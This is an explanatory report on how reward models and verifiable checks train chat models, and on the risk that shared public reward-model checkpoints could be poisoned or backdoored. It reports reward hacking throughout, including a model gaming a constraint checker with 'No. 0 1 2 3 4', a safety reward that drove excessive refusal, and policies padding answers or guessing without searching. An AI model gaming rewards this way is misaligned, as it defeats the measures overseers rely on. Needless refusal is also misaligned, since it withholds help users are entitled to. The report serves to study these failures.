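# Scalar reward models in training for chat, safety and writing, and the poisoning risk of shared public checkpoints

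## Which tasks can be checked, and how reward models score the rest

A reward model is a language model that grades another language model's answers. Developers of chat assistants use one in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) answers a set of prompts. A reward source scores each answer, and training adjusts the policy's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The best-known design is the scalar reward model, which gives each answer a single number and is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning against a reward learned from preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous with ChatGPT. Some developers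 train their own reward model, while others download one that someone else has published and inherit any flaws it has.

In mathematics and programming, the reward now mostly comes from a program that tests the answer rather than from a reward model. Developers call this a verifiable reward. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training failures, separates preference tuning, which trains against a learned judge, from training against a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable if there is a definitive ground truth to measure the answer against, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with creativity. That distinction is a reasonable starting point, but many ordinary requests have a part that a program can check and a part that it can't, and problems arise when only the checkable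 part earns a reward.

### What a program can check

When a mathematics problem has a numerical answer, a program can check the policy's final answer by comparing it with a stored one, but this does not check the reasoning. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that flawed steps can still lead to the correct number, in which case the reward reinforces the flaw. Some mathematics problems also have no numerical answer. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, include proofs and partial credit among the cases that exact checkers cannot handle. This is true at least of proofs in ordinary prose, though a computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language.

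A program with unit tests is similar. The tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They don't check how the code handles inputs nobody thought to include, whether another programmer could read it, or whether the user needed a different function. Still, a passed test is hard evidence that the code does something the user wanted.

Suppose somebody asks for advice on whether to leave a steady job for a start-up, and wants the reply in under 200 words. A checker can count the words and look for the word "savings", but it has no stored answer to compare the advice with, because an open-ended request may have many valid answers, and each may satisfy only part of what the person asked (*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, 2026).

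A program can detect a refusal by looking for the phrase "I can't help with that", but it can't tell whether refusing was right. A question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix may come from a worried parent, and a refusal would then be the worse answer. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a safety task built on questions about images, where one reward scored only the structure of the output and strongly favoured refusal, without checking whether refusing was right. This made the policy refuse too much. Adding a keyword match against reference answers closed the main shortcut, though the reward still did not check whether the answer fitted the image.

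A program can enforce a short story's length, require a title, or penalise repeated phrases, but it can check hardly anything that matters. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) states that open-ended writing can have no verifier of the kind mathematics has, and that models optimised without one tend to produce fluent but poor text.

Researchers have nonetheless tried to extend verifiable rewards to open-ended requests by checking the parts that code can verify. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark that adds 58 kinds of constraint to real user prompts, each with a short Python function to verify it. One constraint requires two declarative sentences for every question. Training on checks of this sort raised the IFBench score of an 8-billion-parameter model from the open Tülu 3 family from 25.5 to 44.6. The same model's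 score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges general chat answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The paper describes the side effects on other benchmarks as slight, which seems to understate a loss of more than a third. In the paper's example, a request for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, models trained on the checks tend to follow the constraint at the expense of the recipe.

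*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports starker cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro earned 9.33 out of 10 from a panel of three language-model judges for its answer to one request. When the researchers added the constraint that the answer contain exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The checker gave this full credit, but the judges gave it 2.00. The researchers then trained small models in five configurations on the checkers alone. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. The exact checks missed the decline in quality, and it took a language model's learned judgement to reveal it.

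Researchers have proposed several ways to restore the missing part. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding the signal of a preference reward model. *VerIF* (2025) checks hard constraints such as length with code and soft ones with a large reasoning model. Yoon and colleagues instead give a bonus to answers whose likelihood, under the policy as it stood before training, falls in the range expected of a normal reply to the request. That kept average quality at 4.59, with a smaller gain in constraint satisfaction (to 34.64). The bonus doesn't require a learned reward, but it can only hold the policy near its earlier quality, as measured by the earlier policy's own likelihoods, and it contains no information about what people prefer.

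### From pairs of answers to a single number

A scalar reward model gets that information from comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), explains that people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. It gives an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which a user asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for recent changes. The user preferred the second reply. The training set includes the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice, so the reward model has to infer whether the user chose the reply for its accuracy, its caution or just its length.

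A reward model is a slightly modified language model. The developer replaces the output layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that has a single output. The network processes the prompt and answer together and produces a list of numbers that represents them (4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B, a Meta model from 2023). The new layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the score.

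To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the scores. If A scores 5 and B scores 3, the gap is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 is about 0.88. The model predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%.

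Training runs this backwards. For each pair in the data, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the choice the person really made:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected).

The loss is about 0.13 when the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores the chosen answer 2 points below. The pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore change its weights the most. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores of chosen answers rise relative to those of rejected ones.

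The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives 105 and 103, but the gap is still 2, the probability is still 88%, and the loss is unchanged. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book, an online textbook, makes the same point with an arbitrary constant. The training data therefore can't determine where zero lies, so a positive score does not mean that an answer is good. Even if both answers in a pair are dreadful, the model still learns to score one above the other. The shift can also differ from prompt to prompt, because the two answers in a pair always share a prompt. This is why Agnihotri and Kapoor say that Bradley–Terry scores mean something only within one prompt. A story that scores 3 is not necessarily better than advice that scores 1.

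### How the number trains a policy

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, only needs reward scores to be comparable within a prompt. The paper notes that GRPO is well suited to reward models trained on comparisons. PPO, an older and widely used method, trains an additional model, often as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO instead has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the estimate.

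Suppose the prompt is a request for a bedtime story about a lost umbrella, and the policy generates four stories. The reward model scores them 4, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is also 1.5. Each story's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.

| Story | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +2.5 | +1.67 |
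| B | 1 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| C | 1 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| D | 0 | −1.5 | −1.00 |

Training now makes every word choice in story A somewhat more likely and those in the other three stories less likely, with the largest decrease for D. Stories B and C become less likely despite their positive scores because they scored below the group average. Adding 100 to all four scores would not change the last column.

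Dividing by the standard deviation means that a trivial difference in reward scores can push the policy as hard as a large one. If the scores had been 0.004, 0.001, 0.001 and 0, the advantages would have been nearly the same. (A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out.) When all the scores in a group are equal, the group gives the policy no training signal. This happens with a pass-or-fail check whenever every attempt fails, and *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a language-model judge that gives every answer the same mark likewise adds no ranking of its own. A scalar reward model rarely produces exact ties, so it nearly always provides a training signal, whether or not its scores are right.

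Developers usually penalize the policy for drifting from its starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of writing better answers. The penalty limits how far the policy can move toward answers that the reward model scores too highly, but it doesn't correct those scores.

### Other ways to grade an answer

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or compare two. It needs no preference data or additional training. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, notes that judges may favour the answer they read first, the longer answer, or an answer they wrote themselves. A judge can also supply a scalar reward. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, asked a judge to rate answers from 1 to 10, then averaged the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge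 gave each one, instead of using the rating it wrote. A judge that puts 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8 yields 7.1. They rescaled this average and used it directly as the reward, and human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those of the untrained starting policy 74% of the time. A technical report that mentions a scalar reward may therefore be describing a prompted judge rather than a trained reward model.

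A generative reward model is a language model trained as a judge, and it writes an assessment before giving its score or verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant training method. The judge reads a prompt and two answers, writes its reasoning, names a winner, and earns a reward of 1 if the winner matches the preference label and 0 if not. GRPO or a related algorithm then trains the judge on this reward. The training data can therefore be the same pairs that a scalar model learns from. According to Pan and colleagues, models that write critiques show the reasons for their judgments and handle unfamiliar data better. However, Agnihotri and Kapoor note that long critiques, sampled many times, become a large share of the cost of each training step.

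A rubric reward scores a response against a written list of criteria. For the question about the start-up, these might include asking about savings, naming a risk on each side, and leaving the decision to the person. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a judge marks each criterion true or false, and each "true" adds that criterion's weight to the score. The developer can add up the weights this way, or give the judge the whole list and ask for one overall grade. Wolfe calls these explicit and implicit aggregation, and notes that a rubric with one criterion, checked by a program, is a verifiable reward. Whoever writes the rubric decides what counts, which is more transparent than relying on a collection of preferences, but a quality missing from the list may add nothing to the score.

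Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without running a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces each answer's score with the logarithm of how much more likely the policy makes that answer than the starting model did, times a constant. Training then raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. A person, a judge, a scalar reward model or a program still has to pick the winner in each pair. Pyatkin and colleagues made such pairs with their constraint checkers.

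### Poisoning and the two questions

All of these reward sources can be wrong by accident. In poisoning, someone deliberately corrupts training data or a reward source to change the model that learns from it. The change may be a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only in the presence of a trigger, such as an odd phrase in the prompt. A scalar reward model would be hard to inspect for poisoning or backdoors because it gives no reasons for its scores, and the scores have no fixed zero, so a corrupted score would not stand out on its own. Reward models are also published as checkpoints, saved sets of weights that anyone can download and reuse, so one corrupted file could in principle influence many policies.

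Whether that is a serious danger in 2026 depends on why developers still use learned scores, now that they have verifiable rewards for some tasks and judges that produce explanations for the others, and on whether many developers rely on the same few public checkpoints. The evidence on the first question is mixed even within a single paper. Agnihotri and Kapoor call Bradley–Terry models the default among scalar rewards, but also report that DeepSeek-V4 dropped scalar reward models for a generative one. The two questions are separate, because a company can train a scalar reward model on its own data without adding to the dependence on shared checkpoints, and a developer who has moved to a generative judge may have downloaded it from the same place as everyone else.

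## What model developers report using, 2025–2026

DeepSeek, NVIDIA and the Japanese research group LLM-jp have described how they trained their recent chat models, and none reports using a scalar reward model for open-ended requests. Each uses a language model as the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a policy that also serves as its own generative reward model. NVIDIA trained a separate judge for the small model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), then revised it for the larger ones in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a related NVIDIA project, reused the recipe for the first judge. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) used no reinforcement learning for *LLM-jp-4*. They scored answers with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and used the scores to build preference pairs for DPO.

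| Model | Date | Reward source for open-ended chat | Reward source for safety | Public, in-house or undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 2026 | The policy itself, judging with rubrics | Not stated separately | In-house |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 2025 | Generative reward model trained from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | The same judge, trained partly on synthetic safety pairs | Public |
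| *Nemotron 3 Super* | March 2026 | New judge from the same Qwen model, guided by written principles | The same judge, plus two safety environments | Public |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, by Yang and colleagues | 2026 | Judge built on the Nano recipe | The same judge, with Nano's safety data | Public base model; exact checkpoint undisclosed |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, as described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | 2026 | Generative reward model comparing the policy's own answers | Not stated | Not stated |
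| Nemotron 3.5 Super, from the same report | October 2026 | Variant of the Ultra judge, comparing each answer with one from Gemma 4 | Not stated separately | In-house |
| LLM-jp-4, by Liu and colleagues | October 2026 | gpt-oss-120b, scoring helpfulness from 1 to 10 | gpt-oss-120b, scoring safety from 1 to 5 | Public |

Reports from these three developers show that large, competitive models can be post-trained without a scalar reward model, and they describe how the alternatives work. But three developers are too few to show what is normal in the industry. Their reports are not evidence of which rewards were used to train Qwen, Kimi, GLM, MiniMax, MiMo or Mistral's models, or of what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do.

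### DeepSeek-V4: one network answers and judges

DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each specialist imitates example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then goes through reinforcement learning with GRPO. DeepSeek checks answers with a rule or a test case where it can. For other tasks, according to the report, developers have traditionally trained a scalar reward model, which requires extensive human annotation. DeepSeek writes that "we dispense with these conventional scalar-based reward models".

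DeepSeek's replacement for the separate scalar reward model relies on training prompts that come with rubrics. For example, given a prompt for a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died, the policy writes several letters. The same network then assesses them against a rubric that might reward warmth and penalise stock phrases. GRPO requires a number for each letter, so the assessment has to end in a score of some kind. The policy therefore still learns from a single number per answer, even though DeepSeek has removed the separate model with its single-number output layer.

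DeepSeek also applies reinforcement learning to the judging, so the same network is trained both to write and to judge. The report does not explain how DeepSeek rewards judgements. The usual method is to reward agreement with human labels, which would explain why DeepSeek still needs what it calls a minimal set of human annotations.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this method makes scoring highly robust, because the judge can draw on the model's own reasoning, and improves performance with less annotation. Both claims are plausible, but DeepSeek's account of the method includes no experimental comparison with a scalar reward model and no example of a rubric, so outsiders can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the judge and how much from well-written criteria.

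A model that grades its own answers may miss its own errors. If it has wrongly learned that two medicines are safe to combine, it will give that advice and probably grade it as correct. The rubric helps only if it covers that interaction. A separate judge may well make the same mistake, especially if it comes from the same model family, but it has some chance of catching it.

The specialists are not the model that DeepSeek released. A final stage, called on-policy distillation, merges them into one. The new model (the student) writes answers to prompts from every field, and training moves its word probabilities toward those of the specialists. The loss is

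loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(student ‖ specialist i),

where wᵢ is the weight that DeepSeek gives to specialist i. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the student is evenly split between two possible next words while the specialist favours the first by 80% to 20%, the divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. It falls to zero when they agree. DeepSeek computes this over the whole vocabulary at each position, which it found more stable than using only the word that the student happened to write.

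In DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, this stage was a round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. Its replacement needs no reward source because the model learns only from the specialists' probabilities. But those probabilities reflect the rewards the specialists received earlier, so a fault in the judge could still reach the released model, even though nothing scores answers at this stage.

### NVIDIA's generative reward model

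NVIDIA keeps the judge separate from the policy. For Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with 31.6 billion parameters, it built a judge more than seven times that size by further training Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model from Alibaba. NVIDIA says it prefers a generative judge because such judges generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so lower the risk of reward hacking. It cites other researchers' work for this and does not report a test of its own.

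The judge receives a conversation, the user's latest request and two candidate answers. It reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of both, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking from 1 (the first answer is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). NVIDIA trained it with GRPO, using this reward:

R = −10·F − |h₁ − h₁*| − |h₂ − h₂*| − |r − r*|.

Here h₁ and h₂ are the judge's helpfulness scores, r is its ranking, and the starred values are the correct labels. F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct helpfulness scores are 4 and 2, and the correct ranking is 2. A judge that outputs 5, 2 and 1 is off by one on both the first score and the ranking, so its reward is −2. A reward based only on picking the right winner would give this judge the full reward, but NVIDIA's formula also penalises it for exaggerating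 the difference.

The labels come from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences; a commercially usable part of the votes cast on the chatbot comparison site LMArena; and a synthetic set of safety examples. In the safety set, the rejected answers include both unsafe replies to harmful requests and needless refusals. The judge therefore learns about safety from pairs of answers, as it does about helpfulness, and can rate a refusal as the worse answer. NVIDIA also showed it each pair in both orders to stop it from favouring an answer because of its position.

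GRPO requires one number per answer, so developers who use a pairwise judge must turn its comparisons into individual rewards. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and comparing every pair would take 120 calls to a very large model. NVIDIA instead puts the answers in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16 calls. Each answer appears in two comparisons, once first and once second, and its reward is the average of its two scores. If the judge gives both answers in a comparison the same helpfulness score, the ranking breaks the tie. For example, if both answers score 4 and the ranking is 2, the first gets 4 + (3.5 − 2) = 5.5 and the second gets 4 + (2 − 3.5) = 2.5.

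As a side effect of training, the policy's responses rapidly grew longer. Most of the growth was in private reasoning that preceded the answer and was hidden from the judge. NVIDIA does not regard this as reward hacking, because the judge did not reward length itself. The policy learned to think longer because this led to better-scoring answers, even on prompts that hardly called for it. NVIDIA added a small adjustment that favours the shorter responses in each group and gives the shortest a bonus if its quality is also near the top. Verbosity then fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

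For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA trained a new judge from the same Qwen model, this time to follow written principles. Developers can write principles for how the assistant should behave when a user asks what it is or raises a safety-related topic, and the judge takes them into account. This gives developers a kind of control that preference pairs don't, because changing a principle is much easier than collecting new votes. NVIDIA used the judge throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning and again in a last stage devoted to human preferences.

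The main stage also had two safety environments (sets of tasks with their own scoring). One aimed to reduce needless refusals. The other trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. To find harder jailbreaks, NVIDIA ran an automated attack on an early version of the model and kept the rewritten prompts that succeeded most often. NVIDIA explains where the prompts for both environments came from and what they were for, but doesn't say what scored the answers.

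NVIDIA published both of these judges as checkpoints.

Yang and colleagues started from the same pretrained model as Nano and used the same preference data and style of judge, but they ran all the comparisons between the 16 answers. Training on checkable instructions, such as a word limit, lowered their model's chat scores, much as Pyatkin and colleagues had found with their constraint checkers. Training with the judge barely affected instruction following. They therefore trained on checkable instructions before using the judge, and relied on later stages to restore the chat scores.

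Part of that repair came from distillation, with one teacher that had itself trained against the judge. The team compared the two routes on ArenaHard v2, a benchmark on which a language model compares chat answers:

| Training from the same starting model | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| Against the judge | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| Against the judge | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
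| Distillation from teachers | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation reached about the same creative writing score as training against the judge in a third of the steps, and did better on hard prompts. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's probabilities, which provide feedback on every word, while the judge's score covers the whole answer. The comparison somewhat overstates distillation's advantage because it counts only the student's steps, not the earlier work of training the teacher against the judge. Creative writing scores rose sharply under both methods, but a language model also marked the benchmark. The rise therefore shows that training on one model's judgments improved scores from another, and human readers might not agree with those scores.

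Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA's largest model of that generation, kept the circular comparisons and gave each answer an overall score. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA trained a new variant of the Ultra judge for Nemotron 3.5 Super, with a penalty on long reasoning that reduces the compute needed for each judgement. Instead of using circular comparisons, the new judge compares every answer from the policy with one fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B-it, an open model from Google. The reward is the mean of the judge's scores on separate rubrics rather than a single overall score.

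NVIDIA gives no reason for the fixed opponent, but a fairly obvious one is that differences in score are then more likely to reflect the answers themselves. In a circle, an answer's score may depend on its neighbours, so a decent answer between two terrible ones can look excellent. The drawback of a fixed opponent is that every score depends on the quality of Gemma's answer. If that answer gets the request wrong, even a mediocre policy will beat it every time, and the comparison will do little to separate good answers from adequate ones.

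NVIDIA again used the policy trained this way as a teacher, one of several specialists it distilled into the released Super model. This alignment teacher received 20% of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30% in the second, which aimed partly at chat quality. NVIDIA had also mixed human-preference training into the earlier general reinforcement learning, so the judge's preferences reached the released model by two routes. The list of checkpoints that accompanies the report does not include the new judge.

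It is hard to judge the changes from these results, because an AI judge found a large gain that human voters have not confirmed. On NVIDIA's internal chat benchmark, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro picks the winner, Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.67% of its comparisons and the older Ultra won 34.27%. On LMArena, where people vote, Super scored 1420 (±12) and Ultra 1426 (±7) after an adjustment for the style of the answers. Without the adjustment, Ultra was ahead by 32 points. Super's LMArena figures are preliminary and rest on 2,328 votes. Super also uses about 4.6 times fewer parameters per word than Ultra, so drawing level is an achievement.

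### LLM-jp-4: a general model picks the pairs

LLM-jp's judge is simpler because the group did not train it. After supervised fine-tuning, each LLM-jp-4 model generated four answers to each prompt, and gpt-oss-120b scored them. For most prompts, the judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 10, based on qualities such as correctness, depth and creativity. For one set of safety prompts, it used a different instruction and a scale from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

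Liu and colleagues then kept a helpfulness pair only if the better answer scored above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points. Scores of 9, 8, 8 and 6 would produce a pair, but scores of 6, 5, 3 and 2 would not, despite the larger gap, because even the best answer was too poor to imitate. A Bradley–Terry model could not support this rule because its scores have no fixed zero. For safety, the better answer had to score above 3, with a gap of at least 1. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other, so that the model would not simply learn to prefer longer answers.

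DPO then used only the order of the two answers, so a pair that scored 10 and 3 counted the same as one that scored 7 and 5. gpt-oss-120b scored every answer, and those scores determined which comparisons the model would learn from. Unlike NVIDIA's scores, they were not used as rewards.

The safety set supplied less than 1% of the training pairs at this stage. It contributed 1,193 of the 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 1,327 of the 144,131 pairs for the 32-billion-parameter model. The earlier fine-tuning also included safety examples. For those, the group kept the original answers from its safety dataset and generated only the reasoning that led up to them.

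Licensing helps explain the choice of judge. LLM-jp wants others to be able to reproduce its models and freely release their own versions, so it builds training data only with models under open-source licences. That excludes OpenAI's proprietary GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, whose terms restrict using them to develop competing models, and Meta's Llama models, whose licences add their own conditions. The policy is meant to make Japan less dependent on foreign developers, but it led LLM-jp to rely heavily on one American model, gpt-oss-120b. That model scored the preference pairs, wrote most of the reasoning and answers used in fine-tuning, and filtered them. Only examples it rated 5 out of 5 on all five quality measures went into training.

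In the group's own tests, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the larger LLM-jp-4 model scored 3.70 out of 5 on Japanese safety questions and 7.82 out of 10 on a Japanese conversation benchmark. OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 3.55 and 7.33. The scores are for the finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of the judge's choice of pairs.

### What the reports leave out

The names developers give to training stages don't reliably show which rewards were used. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA's "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards" stage included an environment in which a language model judged whether the policy had followed subtle instructions across a long conversation. For Nemotron 3 Super, the stage with that name also used the generative reward model. NVIDIA describes the post-training of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the small companion to Super, as supervised fine-tuning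 followed by verifiable rewards. Given how NVIDIA has used the term, this description doesn't rule out a learned judge.

The term "reward model" is used just as loosely, so counting reward models by searching for the phrase would give a nearly meaningless number. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions "reward models tailored to specific success criteria" in its overview, but only its later description of the method shows that none of them is a conventional scalar model. Yang and colleagues use the term for gpt-oss-120b when it grades attempts to repair software. They also mention that an earlier Nemotron-Cascade model combined a reward model with its instruction checks, but don't specify its type.

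A report can name a judge's base model and still leave unclear which checkpoint was used. Yang and colleagues write that they used Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, trained in the style of HelpSteer3, following Nano. That could mean the checkpoint NVIDIA released with Nano or a new one made with the same recipe. The difference hardly matters for evaluating the method, but it matters a lot for poisoning, because two models trained against the same checkpoint would share any backdoor in it, while a second training run on clean data might not reproduce the backdoor.

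A missing detail is weak evidence that something didn't happen. DeepSeek names no separate reward for safety, but it may have written safety criteria into its rubrics, trained a specialist that the report doesn't list, or relied on example answers. Developers may leave such details out because space is limited or because a published safety rubric would help people trying to get around it.

Reports describe a developer's own training, but some models also learn from the outputs of other models whose training the developer never saw. A developer can therefore accurately report that it has stopped using scalar reward models while its training data still carries the effects of someone else's. LLM-jp used no scalar reward model, but its models imitated thousands of answers by gpt-oss-120b, and whatever rewards OpenAI used to train that model shaped those answers. NVIDIA likewise used data generated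 by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to teach Nemotron 3.5 Super a mode with shorter reasoning.

The developers covered here either had the resources to build their own judge or found it enough to prompt a general model. Other developers still download a scalar reward model for the last stage of training, and the choice of checkpoint matters more for them.

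## Two open models that document the choice: Rufus-Air and Apertus

Amazon's Rufus-Air, published in September 2026, relies on a public scalar reward model for its last training stage. The Swiss Apertus project used a reward model from the same series in 2025, then switched to a language-model judge for Apertus 1.5 in October 2026. Both teams describe their data, settings and failed experiments in unusual detail, so outsiders can see what the reward model did and, to some extent, why each team made its choice.

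### Rufus-Air leaves the softest reward until last

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a Chinese pretrained model with 106 billion parameters. It uses mostly public data and no newly commissioned human annotation. Training ran through eight stages, each continuing from the previous stage's checkpoint.

| Stage | Reward source |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | None (the model imitates 9 million public examples) |
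| Reasoning | Answer matching, and programs that check puzzle solutions |
| Coding | Unit tests |
| Instruction following | A list of requirements, checked by code or by a language-model judge |
| General agent | A program that inspects a simulated database after the task |
| Coding agent | The task's own tests |
| Search agent | Qwen3-32B, which compares the final answer with a reference answer |
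| RLHF | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scalar reward model |

The stages mostly run from the hardest reward to game to the easiest, because a gameable reward does less damage if the policy trains on it only briefly at the end. Instruction following comes early even though its judge can be gamed because, according to Chang and colleagues, the policy already came close to meeting the judge's criteria and had little room to exploit it. They acknowledge that this order doesn't protect earlier gains, since each stage changes the same weights.

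The policy found loopholes well before the last stage. When the team added optional qualities to the instruction-following criteria, about ten per request, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers that tried to cover as many as possible. The team fixed this by keeping only criteria that an answer must meet. In the search stage, a bonus for putting the final answer in a box led the policy to guess without searching, so the team dropped the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls. Both fixes changed a written rule. A scalar reward model has no such rule to edit, so a developer who finds a fault in a downloaded one has to work around it or retrain it.

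### What the reward model did for Rufus-Air

Amazon added the RLHF stage because answers had been growing longer without becoming more useful, and because no earlier stage checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content. The team chose reinforcement learning over DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's current answers rather than a fixed set of old ones. It chose Skywork's reward model over one built in-house or trained on newly labelled data because anyone can download Skywork's model and repeat the stage.

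This explains why Amazon wanted a public reward source, but a public language model acting as a judge could also have filled that role. The recipe already used one, Qwen3-32B, in its search stage. Saving compute is a likely reason for choosing a scalar model instead, though Chang and colleagues don't give it. They chose the fairly small Qwen3-32B because the judge had to score 512 attempts at every step. In the RLHF stage, the policy wrote five answers to each of 768 prompts, or 3,840 answers per step. An 8-billion-parameter reward model could score all of them on one server while eight others ran the training.

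To choose prompts, the team considered three public preference datasets and scored their stored answers with the Skywork model. HelpSteer3 supplied part of NVIDIA's training labels, Arena Human Preference contains votes from LMArena, and HH-RLHF is a 2022 collection of conversations from Anthropic.

| Dataset | Usable pairs | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
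| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

HelpSteer3 did badly in training, although these figures suggested it was the best choice because the reward model separated its good and bad answers most clearly. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team concluded that the reward model could not consistently score answers to such varied and complex prompts. Prompts with complicated constraints or tool use were unsuitable for the same reason. Evidently, scoring stored answers well did not guarantee that the reward model would score the policy's new answers well.

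HH-RLHF also failed at first, when training on all 112,052 of its prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding and instruction following. The team then dropped every example whose stored answer was missing, empty or otherwise degenerate, which removed nearly a third of the set. The released model trained on prompts from the remaining 75,815 examples, and the damage reported here is from the earlier run. The filter is slightly odd because this stage never trained on the stored answers, but perhaps a broken answer was often a sign of a broken prompt.

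Amazon therefore chose the dataset with the smallest gap and by far the shortest answers, which average under 80 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Chang and colleagues don't say why they passed over the Arena prompts.

To limit length, the team reduced the scores of overlong answers, but only if the original score was positive, probably because shrinking a negative score would raise it and reward the long answer. However, Bradley–Terry scores have no meaningful zero. If the penalty halves an overlong answer's score, a long answer that scores 4 drops to 2 and loses to a short one that scores 3. Subtracting 5 from both original scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged, but the long answer then scores −1 and the short one −2, so no penalty applies and the long answer wins. Whether the policy learns to be brief on a given prompt therefore depends partly on an arbitrary constant.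 The stored HH-RLHF answers averaged below zero, though a 2026 policy may well score higher on the same prompts.

Training ran for about 29 iterations, less than a third of one pass through the prompts. The team then compared the model before and after training on Arena-Hard v2, where Claude Sonnet 4 judged its answers against those of an early version of GPT-4. The figures are win rates in per cent.

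| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air before RLHF | 83.06 | 38.56 |
| Rufus-Air after RLHF | 89.05 | 52.97 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's chat model | 55.0 | 60.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 74.5 | 61.5 |

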